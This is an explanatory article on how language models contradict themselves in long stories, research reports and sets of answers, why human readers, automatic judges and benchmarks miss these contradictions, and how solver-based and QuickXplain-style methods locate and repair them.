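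Their solution is to have the judge read the whole story but report only contradictions that appear in roughly the last 10,000 words. They applied this to stories written chapter by chapter from a running summary. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's contradiction density rose from 8.5 in 10,000-word stories to 10.6 in 100,000-word stories, and Luna's rose from 5.8 to 7.4. These figures exclude abandoned plot elements, which the judge still counts over the whole story.

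These are increases of 25% and 28%, yet a passage near the end of the longest stories has on average about 19 times as much text before it as a passage in a 10,000-word story. The number of contradictions therefore seems to grow slightly faster than length but far more slowly than the number of pairs of claims. One plausible reason is that most details in a story never come up again.

### Figures that nobody adds up

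*ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the logic of reports that language models wrote from web sources. One of its eight criteria is internal consistency, which requires definitions, premises and numbers to remain compatible throughout a report.

In the main example, a model describes the incomes of nine social strata in China. It assigns 1% of households to the second stratum, 10% to the third, 45% to the fourth and about 25% to the sixth through ninth together. It describes the fifth as "the lower half of 75%" of households, or about 80 million. The other figures imply a total of about 320 million households, so 80 million would be 25%. The shares then add up to 106%, before counting the richest stratum. If "the lower half of 75%" instead means 37.5%, they add up to 118.5%.

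Each share is plausible alone. On the lower reading, no three add up to more than 100%, so a checker would have to add at least four to find the problem. Even then, the total is impossible only if the groups do not overlap, and the model's output does not show whether they do. Zhao and colleagues recommend that a report define its groups, use the same base for every percentage and check that the shares sum to 100%.

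One study identifies claims that are plausible separately but contradict each other as one of three recurring faults in reports that often lost comparisons with others. This analysis covered only weak reports, so it doesn't show how common the fault is. The study's main results don't show this either, because a judge compares two reports on each criterion and a model's score is the share of comparisons it wins. A report with two contradictions can win on consistency if its rival has three.

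People also found consistency the hardest criterion to agree on. Three trained annotators compared each pair of reports, and Zhao and colleagues measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on consistency was 0.42, while the other seven criteria ranged from 0.68 to 0.78. Agreement on consistency was 0.35 when general definitions replaced the guidance written for each pair.

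In *TVIR*, Ma, Bai and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring a rate. They gave nine research systems 100 tasks that required reports with charts and images. GPT-5.2 looked for factual and logical contradictions in each report, and the researchers converted the number it found into a score out of 100. Average scores ranged from 76.2 to 92.4. The scores are not percentages of consistent reports and cannot be compared with the densities for stories.

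Ma and colleagues' own system, TVIR-Agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, had the lowest consistency score of any system but the highest overall score. The same model with its standard search tool scored 84.0 for consistency, so the model alone does not explain the low score. Ma and colleagues suggest that longer, more detailed reports are harder to keep consistent. A score based on the number of contradictions would also be lower for a longer report with the same density of errors.

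TVIR-Agent's way of writing may also contribute. It drafts one section at a time and gives the model only the titles, summaries and subheadings of earlier sections. A figure from an earlier section may therefore be missing from the context when the model needs it again.

A report can be consistent but poorly supported. Gemini 3 Pro's research mode scored 88.5 for consistency but only 15.0 for whether the cited sources supported its statements, and Grok 4.1's scored 89.2 and 17.7. TVIR-Agent running on GLM-4.7 had the highest support score of the nine systems, 68.6, but the second-lowest consistency score, 80.2.

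## Why do readers, automatic judges and benchmarks miss these contradictions?

To find a contradiction, someone has to compare the conflicting statements and check whether they can all be true. Readers may have forgotten the exact wording of the first statement by the time they reach the second. Automatic judges, which are models that evaluate text, list only some of the conflicts in a long text and can rate a report higher because it is longer. A benchmark or monitor that scores one output at a time never compares one output with another.

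### Two novelists and 1,000 planted errors

To validate the checker behind ConStory-Bench, Li and colleagues had a Qwen model write 200 stories containing 1,000 planted errors. Two professional web novelists studied the list of error types, read the stories and recorded both passages of every conflict they noticed. The checker found 550 of the planted errors, far more than the novelists did, and 88.4% of its reports matched a planted error.

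| Category | Planted | Found by the checker | Found by a novelist, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characterization | 200 | 121 | 48.5 |
| Factual detail | 200 | 125 | 13.5 |
| Narrative and style | 200 | 70 | 18 |
| Timeline and plot | 200 | 120 | 40.5 |
| World-building | 200 | 114 | 18 |
| Total | 1,000 | 550 | 138.5 |

The paper's text instead gives the human experts' count as 171 errors. The two figures agree if 171 is the better novelist's count, which would mean the other found 106.

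The gap is widest for factual details such as names, ages and eye colors, where the checker found about nine times as many errors. Readers who remember the gist of a scene can notice a character acting strangely, but they need to remember the exact color to notice that blue eyes have turned green. The difficulty of remembering details can't be the whole explanation, because the novelists did fairly well on timelines, which also depend on details.

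The human figure is weak evidence of how well careful readers would do. The novelists earned a dollar per story and finished all 200 in two days. At eight hours a day, they had less than five minutes per story, enough to read about 1,200 words at an ordinary 250 words a minute. If the stories were as long as ConStory-Bench requires, reading them all would take about 120 hours. The novelists must have skimmed unless the stories were very short.

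The scoring also credits only the errors that the Qwen model planted on purpose. Novelists reported an average of 84 timeline errors each, and fewer than half matched a planted one. Some of the others may have been real contradictions that the model introduced by accident, but they counted as false alarms. The checker was scored the same way, so its true precision could be higher than 88.4%.

An experiment suggests that readers miss contradictions even in short texts. In *The Illusion of Knowing* (1982), Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein told college students to look for contradictions as they read. Students often failed to find one and still rated their understanding of the text as high.

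The March 2026 version of Li and colleagues' own paper contains an example. The text gives GPT-5-Reasoning an average rank of 2.80, while the results table gives 3.05. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two figures are 4.54 and 4.9. Each number looks plausible on its own, and GPT-5-Reasoning comes first either way, so a reader has no particular reason to compare them.

### Undercounting in long texts

Automatic judges also miss contradictions, and they seem to miss a larger share as the text grows. The table gives the error densities from Wan and Chen's trial with complete stories written by an early version of their writing system.

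| Story length | Error subtypes per 10,000 words | Contradictions per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 words | 1.47 | 1.78 |
| 50,000 words | 0.87 | 1.32 |
| 100,000 words | 0.50 | 0.91 |

Subtype density fell by about 40% at each step, while contradiction density fell by 26% and then 31%. Subtype density fell faster because repeats within a subtype don't count.

Longer stories give writers more chances to contradict themselves, so the likelier explanation is that the judge misses more of the contradictions. To address this, Wan and Chen limit the judge's reports to roughly the last 10,000 words. They insert a marker before the last few chapters, and the judge must quote the later of the two conflicting passages word for word from the text after the marker.

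With this method, the finished system's output had 8.4 contradictions per 10,000 words at 20,000 words, 8.9 at 50,000 and 7.2 at 100,000, without the earlier steep decline. The writing system had also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the marker.

The length of the marked part still matters, because the number of reports levels off within it too. One system's last seven chapters came to 9,300 words and its rival's to 10,500, so Wan and Chen added an eighth chapter to the shorter sample to keep its size from inflating the system's score.

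They also tested whether the judge missed contradictions because the two statements were far apart. They planted 120 explicit contradictions in stories of up to 100,000 words, some with almost the whole story between the two statements. The judge reported all 120. In an earlier trial, a weaker judge found 93% in stories of 10,000 to 20,000 words but only 53% in stories of 50,000 to 100,000. So a strong judge can connect two distant statements when the conflict is conspicuous, and its main difficulty seems to be listing every contradiction.

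In the same test, the judge wrongly reported a quarter of the 24 planted consistent pairs as contradictions of the type under test. The marker also gives a rate that can be compared, rather than a full list of faults. To search all of a 100,000-word novel this way, an editor would have to move the marker along and run the judge about ten times.

### Conflicts that the question does not mention

A model can also overlook a contradiction because it was asked about something else. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) tested this with 16 open-weight models. Each prompt gave the rules "if X₀ then X₁", "if X₁ then X₂", and so on to X₅. It also stated that X₀ is true and X₂ is false, then asked whether X₅ is true. X₀ and the rules imply that X₂ is true, so the premises contradict each other, and the expected answer was "Indeterminate".

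Seven of the models were instruction-tuned (trained to follow instructions) and had room only for a short answer. Six of them never gave the expected answer, and the seventh gave it once in 320 trials. Yet all seven answered every question correctly when the prompt contained only a consistent chain of 128 steps. The nine models trained to reason before answering did better on the inconsistent premises, scoring 7.5% to 72.5%.

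Detection depended on where the contradiction appeared in the prompt. Four small reasoning models detected it more often at the end than at the beginning, while two larger ones did better when it came first.

The scores near zero probably exaggerate the weakness. The prompt never told the models to answer "Indeterminate" if the premises conflicted. In the other two parts of the benchmark the right answer was always "True", so a model that followed the chain and ignored everything else would score 100% on those parts and zero on this one. "True" is also defensible, because in classical logic inconsistent premises imply every statement. A model might have noticed the conflict and answered the question anyway. The test included none of the strongest commercial models.

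The result shows that a correct-looking answer is no evidence that the premises behind it agree. Asking about consistency directly may help. The best models in *LogiConBench* usually judged correctly whether statements led to a contradiction, but those were different models on a different task.

An automatic judge can be unreliable even when asked directly about contradictions. Liu and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol to detect five kinds of error, one at a time. Its balanced accuracy was 77.1% for contradictions within a response, the lowest of the five, compared with 82.7% for conflicts with a source document.

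Much of the test material came from ContraDoc, a 2024 collection of news articles, Wikipedia articles and stories with inserted self-contradictions. The rest came from ROSCOE, a collection of step-by-step reasoning. Liu and colleagues also tried decision models, which return a verdict and a probability instead of writing text. One of these, jev, missed 49% of the contradictions in ContraDoc and 81% of those in ROSCOE.

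The different kinds of error came from different datasets, so contradictions may not be harder to detect in general. GPT-6 Sol also had to give its verdict without an explanation, and it might do better if it first wrote out the claims it was comparing.

### Long reports and shifted qualifiers

Judges often compare two reports and choose the better one. Zhao and colleagues tested what influences that choice, using 300 sampled cases. In one experiment they damaged a single aspect of a report's logic, such as its internal consistency. In another they kept the logic the same and changed surface features such as length and formatting. They counted how often a judge preferred the altered report.

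Extra length misled the judges most consistently. Changes to formatting and the mere appearance of evidence also misled them, to a lesser extent. DeepSeek-V3 was the most likely to prefer a report with damaged logic, while GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so far less often.

Longer texts tend to contain more contradictions, so a judge that rewards length may choose the less consistent report.

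OpenAI's o3, by contrast, was relatively likely to accept reports with missing steps in the argument or poor links between neighboring sentences. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason fill such gaps themselves. Filling gaps could also hide a contradiction, since a judge can reconcile two different revenue figures by assuming they refer to different years. That assumption is sometimes right, but the report should state the years.

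Zhao and colleagues also compared judges' overall choices with those of trained experts. They counted a judge as agreeing only if it chose the experts' winner whichever report came first. GPT-5 agreed with the experts on 63% to 72% of pairs, depending on where the questions came from. GPT-4.1 agreed on 71% for questions from the Chinese site Zhihu but only 34% for questions from Quora. A judge that Zhao and colleagues trained for the task agreed on 73% to 75%.

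Contradictions are harder to spot when the wording barely changes. *RankJudge* tests 21 judges on pairs of conversations in which one conversation has a flaw in a single turn. In the contradiction cases, a later turn typically changes a qualifier from an earlier turn. To get credit, a judge must correctly identify the worse conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw.

The judges' ratings, on a scale like that used for chess players, ranged from 1,959 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 762 for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. On a pair with a difficulty rating of 1,000, Gemini 3.1 Pro would be fully right more than 99% of the time and gpt-oss-20b about 20%. These ratings cover all seven types of flaw, of which self-contradiction is one.

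The judges disagreed more about contradictions than about some other flaws. All 21 judges got the same result on only two of 96 contradiction pairs, compared with 52 of 156 pairs in which the flaw was an invented answer. The weakest judges often labeled contradictions as evasion (failure to answer directly). They may have detected a problem without identifying the conflict with an earlier turn. Someone repairing an answer they think is evasive will rewrite it without checking it against the earlier turn.

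The benchmark may also leave out some of the subtlest contradictions. Its makers remove the 5% of pairs that judges find hardest, because a human audit found that unclear or wrong labels were concentrated there. This is sensible, but most judges fail on both mislabeled pairs and very subtle contradictions, so the two can look alike in the results.

### One output at a time

A typical benchmark scores each answer and averages the results:

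S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

A benchmark scores each answer separately, so the overall score cannot show whether two answers conflict. Suppose a test contains ten pairs of equivalent yes-or-no questions, and two models each answer 16 of the 20 questions correctly, scoring 80%. The first model gets both questions wrong in two pairs, so its answers agree in all ten pairs. The second model gets one question wrong in each of four pairs, so it contradicts itself in those four.

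If a benchmark has a correct answer for every question, a model that contradicts itself still loses at least one mark, but the score doesn't show that its answers conflict. The problem is larger in open-ended work, where there may be no answer key.

*RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for example, presents a benchmark of 8,160 yes-or-no checkpoints for long financial research reports, such as whether a report names a company's competitors. A judge selects the passages that bear on each question and checks whether they contain the required analysis. The main score is a weighted average of the results.

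This design avoids one of the weaknesses Zhao and colleagues found, because padding a report produced no detectable increase in its score. But the score measures whether the analysis is present, not whether it is correct. The market report with a current size of $4.0 billion, growth of 10% and a forecast of $8.0 billion could pass a separate checkpoint for each figure. Wang and colleagues assess the validity of arguments separately and leave it out of the score, partly because their two judges agreed too little about it.

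Benchmarks that test the judges have had the same gap. Seven of the eight earlier judge benchmarks that *RankJudge* lists for comparison use single-turn responses, so they have no later turn that could contradict an earlier one. *RankJudge* covers contradictions within a conversation, but not between separate conversations.

Monitoring a deployed system has the same limit if the monitor receives one response at a time. Liu and colleagues' judges, for example, receive a single response with the instruction and source material where available. At the prices in their test, the cheapest decision model could check about 60,000 responses for a dollar, so a company could afford to screen everything its chatbot writes. The screening would still miss a conflict between answers to two customers, because no single input contains both.

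The two conflicting answers about HTTPS that Kim and colleagues collected both scored highly for quality, which shows that quality scores can miss a contradiction completely. A monitor could catch such a conflict only by keeping earlier answers and finding the ones on the same subject, because there are soon too many possible comparisons to make them all.

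## How can a set of answers be checked for contradictions?

To check a set of answers, a program splits them into single claims, works out what each claim refers to, and groups related claims. It then tests each group for contradictions, locates the conflict in any group that fails, and repairs it. Errors carry over from one step to the next. For example, if splitting drops a claim's date, later steps can produce a contradiction that was not in the answers. Existing methods differ mainly in how they test the claims. Some use a language model to check whether the claims are consistent, while others translate them into logic and run a solver.

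### Splitting answers into claims

Methods for splitting a text into simple claims come from automatic fact-checking, where a program looks for evidence on each claim. *CREDENCE* (2026) uses the example of a sentence that gives the dates of Albert Einstein's theory of special relativity and his Nobel Prize. Splitting the sentence at "and" leaves the claim "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921", which nobody can check without knowing who "he" is. The program therefore replaces the pronoun with Einstein's name.

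Other context is harder to restore. A program might extract "the market grows 10% a year" from the market report but drop the heading that limits the section to Europe. The claim could then seem to conflict with a worldwide forecast. A program can also miss real contradictions. If one answer names a company and another calls it "the market leader", a program that doesn't connect the two will not compare the claims.

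Splitting can also remove words that determine whether the answer asserts a claim at all. For example, an answer may report that a trade body expects the market to double and a ministry expects no growth. If splitting drops the attributions, this accurate report of a disagreement becomes two contradictory claims. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) prompts the model to identify relations such as attribution ("X says Y"), condition, time order and negation before it splits a sentence.

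Some sentences can be read in several ways, and the context does not settle which is right. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) introduced Claimify, a method that detects such sentences. Earlier methods ignored this ambiguity or assumed that context would always resolve it. In a contradiction check, setting these sentences aside for a person to read is probably safest, since a wrong guess about their meaning could create a false contradiction or hide a real one.

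A program that discards repeated claims before testing for contradictions could discard one of two claims that contradict each other. *CREDENCE* looks for repeated claims by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning, and treats a similarity of 0.92 or more as repetition. "The market was worth $4.0 billion in 2024" and "the market was worth $6.0 billion in 2024" differ by one digit and may well pass that threshold.

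### Why comparing pairs is not enough

Grouping claims reduces the number of tests, but it misses any conflict whose claims are split between groups. If a program sorted the market claims by year, it would put the 2024 value and the 2027 forecast in separate groups and miss the conflict. Putting the growth rate in both groups would not help unless one group contained all three claims.

Comparing every pair of claims also misses the market conflict, because any two of the three figures can be true together. He and colleagues prove that sets like this, which are contradictory only as a whole, exist in many sizes. Their construction works like a work schedule. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla each work one of two shifts, and a report makes three claims: Ann and Ben work different shifts, Ben and Carla work different shifts, and Carla and Ann work different shifts. Any two of these claims can be true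 together, but not all three. With four people and three shifts, there are six such claims, and any five can be true together, but not all six. The pattern continues for larger numbers, so checking groups of a fixed size can't certify that every set is consistent.

Testing every possible group of claims is impractical. Thirty claims have 435 pairs, 4,060 triples and about a billion subsets (2³⁰). A perfect checker would need only one test of all thirty claims to certify a consistent set. If the set failed, however, the program would still have to find which claims to remove.

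Finding the smallest repair can take exponentially many tests. Suppose every group of 14 from the 30 claims is consistent, no group of 16 is, and at most one group of 15 is. There are about 155 million groups of 15, and in the worst case a program has to test all of them to learn whether one is consistent. He et al. show that the general problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that solves every case. Practical methods rely on most sets of claims having only a few small conflicts.

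Judging a whole set at once can also be difficult. He and colleagues give an example that amounts to a chain of claims about a switch. Its position on Tuesday was the same as on Monday, its position on Wednesday was the opposite of Tuesday's, and so on, until the last claim puts it back in its Monday position. The chain is consistent only if the number of reversals is even. Changing any one claim from "same" to "opposite" makes a consistent chain inconsistent, so a checker must take every claim into account.

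### False alarms and misses

A checker's false alarm rate, α, is the share of consistent groups in which it reports a conflict. Its miss rate, β, is the share of inconsistent groups that it passes as consistent. Both rates depend on the kind of claims and usually on the size of the group, so rates measured on one benchmark may not apply to another task.

False alarms accumulate. If a checker makes independent errors on q consistent groups, the chance of at least one false alarm is

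1 − (1 − α)^q

A set of thirty claims contains 435 pairs. If the claims are all consistent and a checker wrongly flags 1% of pairs, it will report about four false conflicts on average, and the chance of at least one is almost 99%. Checking claims in larger groups takes fewer tests, but language models tend to judge large groups less reliably.

Repeating each test and taking the majority verdict reduces random errors but not systematic ones. If a checker wrongly treats two job titles as mutually exclusive, it will report a conflict between them every time.

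### Locating the conflict

When a group of answers fails the consistency check, a program can locate the conflict with QuickXplain. This method returns a minimal conflict set, meaning a contradictory set of answers that becomes consistent if any one of them is removed. Junker (2004) introduced it in *QUICKXPLAIN* to explain why a set of constraints has no solution. Rodler (2020) notes in *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm* that engineers also use it to diagnose faults, verify systems and build recommender systems.

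Suppose a program has extracted eight claims from a longer version of the market report:

1. The largest supplier had 25% of the market in 2024.
2. The largest supplier's sales in this market were $1.5 billion in 2024.
3. The market was worth $4.0 billion in 2024.
4. The market grows 10% a year from 2024 to 2027.
5. Most buyers are hospitals.
6. The largest supplier has its headquarters in Japan.
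7. The market will be worth $8.0 billion in 2027.
8. Two suppliers merged in 2023.

Claims 3, 4 and 7 form the familiar conflict. Claims 1, 2 and 3 also conflict, because 25% of $4.0 billion is $1.0 billion, not $1.5 billion.

QuickXplain splits the list in half and keeps the claims of one half in the test as background while it searches the other. This lets it find a conflict that spans both halves, such as the one between 3, 4 and 7, which testing each half on its own would miss. If the background alone is already inconsistent, the claims being searched are not needed for a conflict, so QuickXplain drops them.

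| Test | Claims in the test | Verdict | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8 | Inconsistent | There is a conflict to find |
| 2 | 5–8 | Consistent | Any conflict needs a claim from 1–4 |
| 3 | 3–8 | Inconsistent | Drop 1 and 2 |
| 4 | 4–8 | Consistent | Keep 3 |
| 5 | 3 and 5–8 | Consistent | Keep 4 |
| 6 | 3 and 4 | Consistent | The conflict also needs a claim from 5–8 |
| 7 | 3, 4, 7 and 8 | Inconsistent | Drop 5 and 6 |
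| 8 | 3, 4 and 8 | Consistent | Keep 7 |
| 9 | 3, 4 and 7 | Inconsistent | Drop 8 |

The search ends with claims 3, 4 and 7. It has found only one of the two conflicts, so the program has to test the set again after the repair.

A simpler method, deletion filtering, removes one claim at a time and leaves it out if the rest are still inconsistent. It would also take nine tests here, including the first test of the whole set, but QuickXplain's advantage grows with the size of the set. To find a conflict of k claims among N, deletion filtering takes about N tests, while the number QuickXplain takes grows in proportion to k log N. With a three-claim conflict among 1,000 claims, k log₂ N is about 30, so even with a constant factor of two or three, QuickXplain needs far fewer tests than the roughly 1,000 that deletion filtering takes.

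He and colleagues also prove a lower limit. If a set contains a single hidden conflict of k claims, any method that always finds it needs at least

⌈log₂ C(N, k)⌉

tests in the worst case, where C(N, k) is the number of groups of k claims and the brackets mean rounding up. Each test has only two possible results, so q tests can distinguish at most 2^q possibilities. For three claims among thirty, there are 4,060 possibilities and the minimum is 12 tests.

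These guarantees assume a perfect checker, and a single error can make the result wrong. If the checker missed the conflict in test 3, the result would also include claim 2, which isn't part of the conflict. If it reported a false conflict in test 6, the search would return claims 3 and 4, which are compatible. A checker that is right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all nine tests right only 63% of the time (0.95⁹).

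### Choosing which claims to remove

A repair has to remove at least one claim from every conflict, and the set of removed claims is called a hitting set. In the example, removing claim 3 is enough because it belongs to both conflicts. A repair that keeps claim 3 has to remove at least two other claims. Finding the smallest hitting set can be slow, so He and colleagues use a greedy method that repeatedly removes the claim involved in the most remaining conflicts. For u conflicts, this method removes at most 1 + ln u times as many claims as necessary.

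The greedy method helps only if the program has several conflicts to consider together. QXR, the full procedure from He and colleagues, finds one conflict in each inconsistent group, removes a hitting set and tests again. If claims 1–3 formed one group and claims 3, 4 and 7 another, QXR would find both conflicts in the same round and remove claim 3. In their main experiments, however, the whole set is a single group, so each round finds one conflict and removes one claim to break it. In the example, QXR might then remove claim 7 first and claim 1 next, although removing claim 3 alone would have been enough.

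With a perfect checker, the number of tests is at most proportional to

I · m · (1 + k log N)

where I is the number of rounds, m the number of groups, k the size of the largest conflict found and N the number of claims. The bound is low when conflicts are few and small. It is not low in every case, because I and k can both grow with N.

The smallest repair may be wrong. Removing claim 3 seems reasonable here because a 2024 value of $6.0 billion would fit everything else, but claims 1 and 7 could both be false instead. To take reliability into account, He and colleagues suggest giving each claim a penalty for removal, high for a figure from audited accounts and low for one from an unsourced forecast, then minimizing the total penalty. *Certified Coherent Reasoning for LLMs via Weighted MaxSAT and Belief-Revision Geometry* applies a similar idea to answers. The model supplies candidate answers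 with preference scores, and a solver selects the combination with the highest total score that satisfies the logical constraints. It also produces a certificate that others can verify. If the model gives a false answer a high score, this method may keep it and reject a true one.

Sometimes nothing should be removed, because two sources may disagree for good reasons and deleting one can suppress valid minority evidence. He and colleagues warn that "consistency should not be equated with truth". For a report on a disputed question, it may be better to print both figures and say that they conflict.

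### QXR against a single judgment

He et al. tested QXR on claim sets built from two fact-checking datasets, VitaminC and FEVER. They compared it with a direct method in which the same language model reads all the claims once and returns the largest consistent subset.

The main measure is recall, which here means the share of sound claims that the method keeps, not the share of contradictions it finds. A claim is sound if it belongs in a correct minimal repair. If several minimal repairs are possible, the scoring uses the one closest to the method's result. Precision is the share of kept claims that belong in that repair.

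| Judge | VitaminC recall, direct | VitaminC recall, QXR | FEVER recall, direct | FEVER recall, QXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.854 | 0.975 | 0.805 | 0.977 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.877 | 0.983 | 0.833 | 0.977 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.617 | 0.957 | 0.901 | 0.947 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.574 | 0.968 | 0.984 | 0.958 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.730 | 0.990 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.926 | 0.995 | 0.975 | 0.980 |
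| Mistral Large 2 | 0.603 | 0.978 | 0.780 | 0.990 |

QXR kept more of the sound claims than the direct method in every comparison except the one with Opus 4.6 as the judge on FEVER. The direct method usually removed far more claims than necessary. But QXR had slightly lower precision with five of the seven judges on VitaminC and six of the seven on FEVER, so it left more contradictions in place.

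A typical VitaminC set has 28 claims and four contradictions, so 24 claims can stay. With Sonnet 4.5, the direct method discarded an average of about nine of those 24 and left almost no contradictions, while QXR discarded about one and left roughly 0.6 contradictions per set. The direct method might be preferable for an editor who wants to remove contradictions even if many claims that could stay are lost.

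He and colleagues combine precision and recall in an F1 score, but a method that removed nothing would also score well. On VitaminC, it would have a recall of 1 and a precision of about 0.86, for an F1 of about 0.92. Six of the seven judges scored lower than that with the direct method. QXR scored between 0.960 and 0.981, which is better than removing nothing, but its lead over the direct method is partly due to that method's low F1 scores.

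The largest gain may come partly from a formatting problem. With the direct method, Opus 4.6 had a precision of only 0.654 on VitaminC, well below the 0.86 for keeping every claim. Some replies may have failed the required format, a list containing the full text of every claim kept. This is more likely than the alternative, that the model removed sound claims more readily than conflicting ones. If about a third of the replies scored zero because of their format, that would explain the low precision.

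The two datasets also provide little evidence on conflicts that involve three or more claims. Every planted contradiction in VitaminC is between two claims, so a checker that compared all pairs could in principle find them all, using 378 tests for 28 claims. He and colleagues did not compare QXR with such a checker because pairwise methods require a lot of computation and cannot certify a whole set, but on VitaminC the comparison would have shown whether QXR is better than this obvious alternative.

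FEVER is closer to the harder case. Each of its conflicts consists of a false claim and a set of evidence that refutes it, and some sets may contain several sentences that refute the claim only together. He and colleagues report an average of 4.8 conflicts per set but not how many claims each conflict involves. If most evidence sets have one sentence, most FEVER conflicts are pairs too. The conflicts overlap, since removing an average of four claims resolves them all. Neither test isolates conflicts like the one in the market report, so the results do not yet establish that QXR helps with them, although the theory explains why it should.

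A third test used RAMDocs, a collection of questions with conflicting retrieved documents. QXR raised the F1 score for four of five models but lowered it slightly for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 0.882 to 0.870, because precision fell by more than recall rose. This result and the Opus 4.6 result on FEVER suggest that the search is most useful when a model is poor at judging the whole set. For a typical VitaminC set, a search with four rounds and pairs among 28 claims needs roughly 40 tests times a constant factor, while judging the whole set takes a single request.

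### Translating answers into logic

If a solver finishes, its result is always correct about whether a set of formulas can all be true together. Salla and colleagues use one to test the commitments a language model makes by answering "entailed" or "contradicted". The model writes each commitment as a formula, and after every answer the solver tests whether the premises and all the commitments so far can be true together.

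For the market report, let v be the 2024 value and w the 2027 value, in billions of dollars. With allowance for rounding, the three claims become

3.95 ≤ v ≤ 4.05

1.313v ≤ w ≤ 1.349v

7.95 ≤ w ≤ 8.05

The middle line represents three years of growth at 9.5% to 10.5%. At the highest rate, w is at most 1.349 × 4.05, or about 5.46. This is below the required 7.95, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable" for the formulas.

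The solver can also return an unsatisfiable core, a group of formulas that conflict on their own. The core may contain formulas that aren't needed for the conflict, and deletion filtering can remove them. *From Errors to Proofs* (2026), which repairs programs that language models write for constraint problems, uses deletion filtering because each solver test takes almost no resources compared with a call to a language model. QuickXplain's reduction in the number of tests matters more in QXR, where every test is a call to a language model.

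Salla and colleagues give the core back to the language model and ask for a repair. The model may change its latest answer, weaken the formula or withdraw an earlier answer that appears in the core. Among repairs that pass the solver's check, the program chooses the one that withdraws the fewest earlier answers. After two failed attempts, the program changes the latest answer to "unknown".

This preference makes the result depend on the order of the questions. If the model first gives the wrong 2024 market value and later a correct growth rate and forecast, the program will tend to change the forecast. In their tests, allowing earlier answers to be withdrawn raised set-level consistency only slightly, from 0.89 to 0.91.

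The benchmark has 390 case files covering relations, schedules, policies and cases with missing information. The table gives the results for DeepSeek-R1.

| Method | Per-question accuracy | Set-level consistency | Time, relative to direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 0.80 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.84 | 0.60 | 1.16 |
| Majority voting, 20 samples | 0.86 | 0.63 | 2.75 |
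| Solver check | 0.82 | 0.88 | 1.30 |
| Solver check and repair | 0.85 | 0.94 | 1.55 |

The other four models in the full comparison improved by similar amounts, from 0.46–0.55 to 0.88–0.92. Check and repair took 44% to 58% longer than direct answers. Majority voting took longer still but improved consistency only slightly, because it settles each question separately.

Most of the improvement comes from the check alone. Averaged over the five models, set-level consistency was 0.52 without a solver, 0.84 when the program replaced conflicting answers with "unknown", 0.88 when the model retried without the core, and 0.91 when it retried with the core. Providing the core therefore added three percentage points.

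Replacing answers with "unknown" is an easy way to become consistent. Mohammad and Hasan, in *Coherence Under Commitment*, describe this as coherence achieved vacuously and propose a commitment score to detect it:

c(φ) = p(φ) + p(¬φ)

where the two terms measure how strongly the model commits to a statement φ and to its negation. A model that commits to neither scores zero, however consistent it is.

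Salla and colleagues report that the share of "unknown" answers stayed between 16% and 19%, and argue that abstention therefore does not explain the gain in consistency. But in a second test of DeepSeek-R1, the solver check raised set-level consistency from 0.62 to 0.92 while the share of "unknown" answers rose by only one percentage point. If the check repairs a set by changing at least one of its roughly five answers to "unknown", the share should have risen by about six points. Some "unknown" answers may also have changed to definite ones, but the published figures do not explain how.

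It is also odd that consistency reached only 0.94. A program that accepts an answer only if the set remains satisfiable, and otherwise records "unknown", should always end with a consistent set if the premises are consistent. The remaining failures probably come from faulty translations, solver timeouts or abandoned repairs.

*LogicVault* takes much the same approach. It translates each response into first-order logic, which can express statements about "all" and "some", and uses the Z3 solver to check it against all earlier commitments. If it finds a conflict, it gives the language model a minimal set of conflicting statements. It also has a module that handles changes in the facts, whereas the premises in Salla and colleagues' case files stay fixed. This matters in real conversations, where a figure from a new audit, for example, should replace the old one without counting as a contradiction.

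Across six models and 500 scenarios, *LogicVault* reduced contradictions between answers by 78%. Salla and colleagues' average results imply a similar reduction of 81% in the share of inconsistent sets, from 48% to 9%. The two reductions measure different things on different questions, so they don't show which system is better. They suggest that the approach works when questions translate well into logic. However, fewer contradictions don't necessarily mean that the repaired answers are more accurate.

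### What logic does not capture

The solver checks only the formulas, so a bad translation of the original sentences can produce a definite but wrong result. Two people examined a sample of Salla and colleagues' translations and judged 91% to 95% of them correct, depending on the type of case. If these rates apply to single answers and errors are independent, about 68% of sets of five answers would have no translation error.

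According to Salla and colleagues, every faulty translation in the sample led the program to answer "unknown", so none produced a false verdict of consistency. This safeguard works when the solver rejects a malformed formula, but it is less clear how it would catch a valid formula with the wrong meaning. Their description of the sample is also inconsistent, since the text describes 100 cases, 25 of each type, while the table lists 40 of each type.

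*Prove What You Can* (2026) shows how such errors go unnoticed. Its repair step changed 378 answers to logic questions, 52 of them wrongly. In 41 of those 52, the translated premises contradicted each other. Contradictory premises imply every statement, so the program, which tried to prove each statement before its negation, labeled all 41 "true". Another 28 answers also came from contradictory premises but happened to be correct.

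Some of these errors came from the phrase "either … or". In 17 cases the translation allowed both options to be true, although the puzzle meant exactly one. If the phrase is the condition of a rule, the rule then wrongly applies when both options are true, which can create a contradiction.

A program can detect inconsistent premises by testing them on their own. In one example from *Sequent-Prover* (2026), which trains a small language model to use Z3, the model finds that both a statement and its negation conflict with the premises. It then tests the premises alone and confirms that they are inconsistent. The test doesn't show whether the error is in the original text or the translation, so someone still has to compare the two.

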